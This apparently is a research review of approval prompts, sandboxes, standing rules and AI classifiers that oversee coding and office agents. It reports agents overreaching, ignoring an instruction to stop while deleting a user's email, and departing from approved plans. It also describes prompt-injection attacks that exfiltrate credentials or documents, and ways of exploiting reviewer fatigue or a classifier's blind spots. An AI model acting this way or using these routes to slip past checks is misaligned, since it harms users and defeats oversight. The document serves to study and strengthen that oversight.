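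The new display also seemed to make people more confident in their mistakes. With the old display, they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one. With the new display, the ratings were nearly the same (4.82 and 4.71), so people no longer had a feeling of doubt to prompt a second look. The samples were tiny, and the interval for the rise in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

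Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when it had not. The ticks may have worked like the explanations that made people more likely to accept an AI's answer without helping them find its errors.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the screens became more informative, but all the statements on those screens were true. An approval prompt should therefore show a requirement as met only if something other than the agent has checked it. It should also list the agent's assumptions, such as an estimated ticket price. Participants in the second study valued seeing these assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors.

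### What a command does

A prompt can leave out what will happen after approval as well as what came before, because a short command can start a long chain of other programs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` does. The approval prompt shows the same command in a project where `clean` deletes only the build folder and in one where it deletes the source code and the project's saved history.

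Even a command that calls no other programs can have an unexpected effect. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory unless it is marked as ordinary text.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask which files, account or machine a command touches, whether they can reverse it, and whether it could expose a password. On some prompts, pressing Ctrl+E shows an explanation of the command and its risk. Claude Code writes this explanation without running the command, so any effects it describes are predictions.

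Wu and colleagues compared predicted effects with observed ones. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's restricted environment, runs the command there with no internet access, and records what happens. It then gives an AI model a short report of the effects, including changed files, attempted network connections and any reading of passwords. Caper keeps the results if the model allows the command and restores the saved copy otherwise.

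They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same model reviewed the commands with three different sets of information:

| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
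| These and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| These and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicted effects helped the model prevent most of this harm, but the model still blocked more than half of the harmless twins. Observed effects let it tell most dangerous commands from their harmless twins. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

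Because the reviewer was a model, the experiment shows which facts distinguish the two kinds of command, but not how well people would use them. A report of the effects may not be enough for a less capable reviewer. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker model the observed effects, the share of safe twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A person who doesn't know what a changed file is for could make the same mistake.

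People could at least read such a report quickly. In a larger set of tasks, Caper's typical report was 0.9 kilobytes long, or roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of what the command did. A prompt for the second project in the earlier example could be shorter still:

```
You asked for   remove old build files and compile again
Command         make clean && make
Effect          deletes the source code and its saved history
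```

Tools for trying out a command already exist. *ShellVis* (2026) describes `try`, a Linux program that lets a person run a command and inspect its effects before they reach the real system. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, it thought the changes were part of the task, but the user could still reject them.

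### Tying approval to what runs

The action that runs can differ from the one a person approved, so an approval should cover only the exact action under review and, where possible, the effects observed during that review. Caper does this by keeping the results of the trial run if the reviewer allows the command. Running the command again after approval would be less reliable, because a program can behave differently depending on the time, chance or its environment. Malicious code might also detect the trial and do no harm until it is over, or delay the damage until a later command.

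A proposal can be inaccurate even when the approval is tied to it. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the proposal the approver was asked about, and tests it on an AI model that handles loan requests. The system's checks stopped every loan that the model declared to be over its limit, but let through several where the model declared less than the customer had requested. The reviewer of such a loan would need to see the amount on the customer's application as well as the amount the model declared.

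A trial run also can't undo effects outside the restricted environment. An agent can't take back an email it has sent, so the prompt has to show the message and its recipients beforehand. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The same participants did not want interruptions while the agent searched for files. Previewing every step may not be possible, because later actions can depend on results the agent doesn't have yet.

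## When should a person be asked, and can rules set in advance replace prompts?

Every approval prompt costs the reviewer time and attention, so a harness should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth it. A prompt pays for itself if

chance of harm × cost of the harm × catch rate > cost of the reviewer's time + chance the action is harmless × false refusal rate × cost of a false refusal

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying ten hours of work, and the reviewer catches half of the destructive ones. Asking the reviewer then saves three minutes per action on average. If reading the prompt takes 30 seconds, and the reviewer refuses 5% of harmless actions and each refusal loses ten minutes, asking takes about one minute per action on average, so it is worth it. But if the catch rate is 15%, close to what Anthropic measured in its testers, asking saves only 54 seconds, slightly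 less than the time it takes.

This comparison treats each prompt separately. If the catch rate falls as the number of prompts grows, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, each extra prompt also makes the others less useful.

### How fewer prompts can prevent more harm

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. An agent proposes 100 actions a day. Twenty are hard to undo, and each of these has a 2% chance of being harmful. The other 80 are routine, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. On average, the agent proposes 0.48 harmful actions a day, of which 0.40 are hard to undo.

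| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals the reviewer sees per day | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Catch rate (assumed) | 15% | 50% |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Reading time per prompt (assumed) | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reading time per day | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |

Asking about only 20 actions stops almost three times as many harmful ones, even though 80 run without review. It would still stop more if the catch rate rose only from 15% to 19%. But the harness has to choose the right 20. If it picked them at random, the reviewer would see a fifth of the harmful proposals and would need a catch rate of 75% to match the first column.

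*Oversight Has a Capacity* explores the same trade-off in a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until they have answered C prompts, and then gets worse with each one:

reliability after n prompts = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 62% by the 44th prompt and reaches its floor of 20% by the 65th. An AI model scored 125 agent actions for risk, and the simulated harness referred those above a threshold to the reviewer. When it referred 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, the lowest share at any threshold tested. When it referred every action, 57% got through. The pattern was the same with capacities of 10 and 50.

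The pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and 64% isn't a sensible target for a real agent, because the author labeled two thirds of the 125 actions dangerous. The simulation also overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, since real ones miss a lot from the start.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires in this way. In another simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the harness referred 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, and never when the harness referred 26%.

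Choosing which actions to refer to a person is also partly a matter of judgement. A language model played three reviewers, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and labelled the 125 actions as each. Agreement between the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This doesn't measure how much people disagree, but a single threshold for referral is still unlikely to suit every user.

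### Choosing when to check a long task

In a long task, when an agent asks for approval can matter as much as which action it asks about. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the same four stages: they confirmed the error, traced it back through the steps to where it began, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

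Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end, because an early mistake could spoil everything after it. They also didn't want to check every step, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself."

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the user's expected time. If the user last checked at step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = check(j) + P(no error by j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [inspect(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

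The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time from step k to the end, if all later checks come at the best moments. A program starts from the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best schedule.

Long gaps between checks save time if nothing goes wrong, but make each error slower to find and repair. If each step is 90% reliable, ten steps all go right only 35% of the time. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps were at most 70% reliable, but only one check, at the end, when they were 99% reliable.

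Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks where the error happened early, which took about 29% less time, while tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer because of the extra checks.

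The 13.54% figure probably overstates the average saving, because all the paired runs behind it seem to have contained an error. At the reliability Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and extra checks would only have added time to those runs. The experiment also didn't compare the schedule with checking every step, so it provides little evidence about replacing constant prompts with fewer ones.

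More importantly, the model measures efficiency, not safety. It measures an error only by the time needed to repair it, and assumes users recognise every error when they check. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step gets one check at the end, even if step seven sends a confidential file to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues leave such harms to future work, but suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

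### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

A harness can rarely determine the exact chance that an action is harmful, but it can sort actions by how much damage they could do and how hard that damage would be to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It also recommends steering agents towards reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending an email, or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. Mistakes then do less lasting damage, so there is less need to ask for confirmation.

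People can also review reversible work in batches. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so the user can judge related actions as a whole. Batch review protects the user only if the harness can hold back or undo the changes, so it wouldn't help with a payment or a message to a customer.

The case for tiering rests mostly on reasoning like the worked example and on the browser data, where people heeded warnings that were rare and usually right. Neither tests how many harmful actions a tiered system stops. Existing research also doesn't settle which actions should need a person's approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about Magentic-UI, the web agent that offers both plan review and approval of risky steps, and adds that the question is hardest when one person supervises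 many agents.

Sorting mistakes are dangerous because a risky action can land in a tier that nobody reviews. Yan built a program in which an AI model sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as deleting or spending, and tested it on 120 tools, including many ambiguous ones. In a simulated ban on each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When it classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, five received different action labels across runs.

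Mistakes at that rate needn't cancel the benefit of asking less. If the harness in the worked example missed 14% of the harmful proposals among the 20, the reviewer would still stop 0.17 harmful proposals a day, more than twice as many as when asked about everything. A bigger weakness is that Yan's program assigns a tier to each tool rather than to each request, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database would fall in the same tier if the agent used the same tool for both.

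### Approving a plan

Plan approval means approving a multi-step plan once instead of approving each step. It can replace dozens of prompts with one decision, made before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but that doesn't show that they read the plans well.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about AI agents' plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them, or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the result or expected to inspect the code later. One said an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

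Felder and colleagues then built a planning tool, also called Waypoint, to direct the reader's attention. It separates assumptions the agent has checked in the code from those it has only asserted, shows the alternatives the agent rejected, and lists tests that the finished work must pass. Users can comment on any part of the plan and send it back.

Sixteen people with software engineering experience planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without. With Waypoint, people made more requests about what the software should do (15 against 7) and about tests or other evidence (20 against 6). Agents then carried out all the accepted plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that users had added with Waypoint and 11 of the 18 added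 in ordinary plan mode.

The better adherence may come from Waypoint's instruction to check each requirement and record the evidence, rather than from better review. Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in ordinary plan mode concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The two sets of commitments were also different.

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised, but they did no better on a quiz about its contents. The experiment included no planted harmful steps, so it did not measure how often participants would catch one.

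In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, on six everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

About half of the participants could read the plans but not edit them. These people distrusted the three flawed plans about as often as the three correct ones, roughly 13% of the time in each case. However, some of the flaws were minor. One flawed plan still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent ran it automatically, so trusting it was often reasonable.

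When people could edit the plans, they slightly improved one flawed plan but damaged all three correct ones, and overall plan quality fell.

Even a perfect review of a plan can't catch a mistake the agent makes later. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When nobody reviewed the plan or its steps, 6% of runs succeeded, compared with 23% when people approved each step. Step-by-step approval caught some errors that plan approval would have missed, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

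An agent may also not follow the plan it wrote. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they had been given. Unless the harness compares later actions with the plan, the user has approved only a description of the work.

### Watching and interrupting

Another option is to let the agent work while a person watches, ready to stop it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies this as one of four ways developers oversee agents, along with setting limits beforehand, planning together and reviewing the results. According to Felder and colleagues, developers rarely monitored their agents. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of software practitioners said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step.

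People find it hard to keep watching an agent because they get no signal about when to pay attention. Six of the eight people in Zhou's first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any time. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because there was too much of it.

The evidence that watching helps comes mainly from a study by Tang and colleagues, in which human supervisors helped agents avoid manipulative website designs. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, so people had to divide their attention. They also felt less in control, and were frustrated when the agent chose between several acceptable options without asking.

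A person also needs a reliable way to interrupt the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and carried on when told to stop. A stop button in the harness would have been safer than an instruction to the model.

### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions. It seems to avoid most of these problems, since the user can think about it calmly and the harness can apply it without fatigue. Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts.

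The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their requests required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Participants used one of three systems:

- **Asked each time** (34 people): they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
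- **Automated review** (44 people): an AI model let eight actions through, all of them required, and referred the other ten to the user.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

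People with standing rules had the weakest protection. They and their rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people asked each time and 54% for those with automated review. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked each time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through.

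The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9 per person. They didn't clearly save time, because people also had to set them up. The whole process took an average of 129 seconds with rules and 142 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Over weeks of use the saving would probably grow, since people set the rules only once.

Most of the rules didn't decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the rules blocked 31, let 15 run automatically and sent 199 back to the user. People then approved 133 of those 199, or 66.8%. Approval rates were higher than in the other groups for all seven actions:

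| Overreach action | Asked each time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
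| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The whole loss came from what people approved when the agent asked, not from the rules themselves. If people with rules had approved the 199 prompts at the same rate as people who were asked each time (40%), they and their rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, practically the same as with no rules.

### Why did people with rules approve more?

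Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. Someone strongly opposed to an agent reading their messages could choose "never" and not be asked, which left more permissive people to answer. But this can't explain the 20-point gap in blocking, because that figure includes everyone in the group, even those whose "never" rules stopped the action.

Writing rules may have made people feel protected. They might have assumed that any action that reached them had already passed some test, much as some participants in the HAT-Lab experiment trusted the agent more after seeing warnings. This is only a guess, because Yan didn't ask people why they approved. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group with the weakest protection.

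People sometimes approved the kinds of action they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in eight example situations. In the group with rules, 56 prompts for overreach matched a situation that the participant had answered with "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have been careless, or they may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete case, such as travel insurance for $12.

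The result also complicates the case for fewer prompts. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people asked each time, 52% for people with rules and 70% for people with automated review. The last two groups approved more overreach than the first, although they should have refused more if fewer and more relevant prompts always sharpened attention. But the session lasted only a few minutes, so nobody had much time to tire of the prompts, and cutting 18 prompts to 11 is a much weaker test than cutting 100 to 20 would be.

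### Why so few rules settled anything

The categories were too broad for most firm answers to work well. "Never spend money" would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride the user had asked for. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have blocked all seven overreach actions and six of the 11 required ones.

Breadth is only part of the explanation. No task required access to private information, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They couldn't know this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent. Some people also hesitated to turn consistent answers into a rule. In 22 cases, someone had answered "allow" to both examples in a category or "never" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

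Yan's study is limited by its simulated setting. It also compared systems that differed in several ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random and then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, which was smaller. The later recruits could have differed from the earlier ones, but their recruitment doesn't explain the result. Among the 94 people in the original random sample, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group asked each time was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Only 16 of those 94 had written rules, so that estimate is less precise.

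### Making rules more specific

Yan suggests showing users which actions a rule would cover and how often choosing "ask" would interrupt them. The system could also propose narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve, such as allowing messages to one person. However, careless approvals could then become permanent permissions.

People also need to be able to revoke rules. A broad "allow" rule that outlasts its task resembles an unlimited token approval in a crypto wallet. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions already granted, although most of the five commercial agents they examined did.

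Rules for a single task could be much stricter than rules for a whole category. For the simulated day, a user could have allowed one airport ride for up to $40 and messages to three named people, and refused all other spending and messages. These rules would have allowed the ride and messages the user requested but blocked the insurance, the lounge pass and the public post. Few people would write such rules by hand, but an agent could draft them as part of its plan, and the harness could enforce them once the user approved. The user would still have to notice if the draft allowed too much, and the harness would have to ask again whenever the task changed unexpectedly.

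## Can automated checks and restricted environments do the reviewing instead?

A harness can avoid most approval prompts without relying on user-written rules. It can run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent's actions can affect, so fewer of them need permission. It can also use automated review, in which a second AI model judges each proposed action in the user's place.

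### Limiting what the agent can reach

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

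A sandbox works the same way whether the agent has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions. It can also stop actions that no reviewer would find suspicious. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting ordinary-looking instructions into Claude Code. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a reviewing model had nothing unusual to catch, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked the credentials file or the outgoing message would have prevented the theft.

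Sandboxes fail when a permitted route leads somewhere harmful. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed traffic to them. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent use this route to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credential.

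Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires network access or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine.

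Fixed limits don't account for what the user wants. A sandbox that allows deletions in a project folder lets the agent delete the only copy of a report as easily as a leftover temporary file. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined whether fixed controls could enforce the rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, which developers write in plain language to tell the agent how to behave. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be.

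Claude Code can block a named command every time, but its built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they don't read the content being saved. Yan's search method found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, so the percentage may differ for the rest. Developers could write their own checks for some of the unmatched rules, but many of the rules still need something that can interpret them.

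### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model for this. Its current documentation gives the order of decisions, which has a few exceptions:

1. The user's standing rules apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Reading files and editing those in the working folder need no review, apart from certain protected files.
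3. A model called the classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, so text from a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach.

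The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because it helps the classifier resist planted instructions. A separate program scans incoming content for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

The automated check judges actions in two passes. The first is fast and leans towards blocking, and the second is slower and reconsiders only the actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, the first pass alone caught 93% of overreach but refused 8.5% of harmless actions. With both passes, the catch rate fell to 83% and the false refusal rate to 0.4%. Anthropic therefore gave up some safety to avoid blocking about 80 of every 1,000 harmless actions. The 83% comes from only 52 real cases,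 so the true catch rate could plausibly be between 70% and 90%.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running unknown code, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems and disabling security tests. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific permission. For example, telling the agent "You can force-push" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history, because the user hasn't said which branch (version of the code) they mean.

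Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even if the user asks for them, including sending code or passwords to an outsider. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next prompt, auto mode turns on again. A limit on refusals like this one suits agents better than a cap on prompts, though one of the agent's first few attempts may still get through.

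### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Runs without a user present and sessions set up for US health-privacy rules still start in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

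OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that need to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven that the reviewer refused, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

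The two companies differ on what the reviewing model should know:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's visible messages | Left out | Included |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Left out | Relevant ones included |
| Returns control to the user after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

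OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the mode, adds that the reviewer can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Looking them up gives it a better chance of learning where a file came from, but exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. They also say that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer guarantees.

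### Does automated review prevent more harm?

Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tester study (89% against 14%). In flagged Claude Code sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it examined, but the comparison is hard to interpret.

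Shares of flagged sessions don't show how often harm occurs overall. That also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged:

sessions with serious harm ÷ all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

This counts only harm in flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same overall rate. Anthropic doesn't publish the share flagged for either mode. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

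The model that graded these sessions had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, much as the classifier does. If both models interpret vague permission too generously, the grader will miss some of the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

Users also chose their own mode, and manual approval would look worse if they kept it for riskier work. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without a prompt, because many users had standing rules that let certain commands run automatically. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people use the two modes than of what would happen if a user switched.

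Blocked actions are weak evidence of prevented harm. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and one of its engineers took this as a sign that auto mode "blocks at the right time". But if 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of including at least one such block.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the attacks that got through to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, but a small minority of all the unseen attacks still got through.

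Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could make the agent do serious harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode accounts for little of this result, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. Review made a larger difference for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with Auto-review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

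Auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They ran the test in April, before later improvements. But Anthropic had noticed the same weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

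### The commands that still get through

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected in August 2026 that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. That is a lot if a single command can destroy a database. Willison still accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. In March, however, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually checks every action.

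Automated review could also lead people to delegate more, which would give agents more chances to do harm. At the rates in the tester study, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as with manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but this doesn't measure the total amount of work. Business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, so an eightfold rise in dangerous commands seems unlikely.

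Willison worries more about attacks than accidents. In one example, a malicious software package comes with instructions to download files before running its tests. The download tool looks like part of an ordinary setup but secretly sends the user's data to the attacker. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. A sandbox without network access would stop this leak, but it would also block legitimate downloads that many projects need.

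### Mistakes that models share

A classifier may also miss the same kinds of actions for everyone who uses it, whereas two developers can overlook different things. An attacker can search for such a gap on their own computer and then use it against many people.

The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In Claude Code, one Claude model usually reviews another's actions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude missed most errors in other models' answers, and combining repeated attempts by the same model brought no improvement.

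As with the Bybit signers, a second reviewing model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the two models miss shares e₁ and e₂ of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent or tend to coincide, then

e₁ × e₂ ≤ share that both miss ≤ the smaller of e₁ and e₂

Two models that each miss 10% of problems could together miss anywhere from 1%, if their errors are independent, to 10%, if they miss the same ones. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing models from different families made their errors less alike but didn't remove the shared blind spot. The study tested models on factual claims rather than agents' actions, so the size of the problem may differ.

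A developer can at least correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, which isn't possible when thousands of users have each got used to clicking "yes". Apollo's second test suggests that such corrections can also help against new attacks.

### Losing sight of the work

People who no longer approve each step may know less about what the agent is doing. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He started another agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Anthropic warns that users find it harder to notice an agent going off track as its commands become more ambitious, and harder still when several agents work together.

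Automated review is also easy to forget about. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't judge how far to trust a safeguard they never see. Claude Code does notify the user of blocked actions and keeps a list of recent ones, but the list doesn't include what the classifier missed, so it could make the user overconfident.

It isn't clear how much understanding people lose in practice. Someone who approved sixty commands by reflex didn't understand the work well either, and may learn more from reading the finished result. Reviewing afterwards is enough for a code change that the user can still reject, but not for a message the agent has already sent.

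### What is left for the person

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each of the agent's tool calls by hand. The engineer at Nuro reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Claude Code users can also write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands while auto mode handles the rest, so they see few prompts and only for serious actions.

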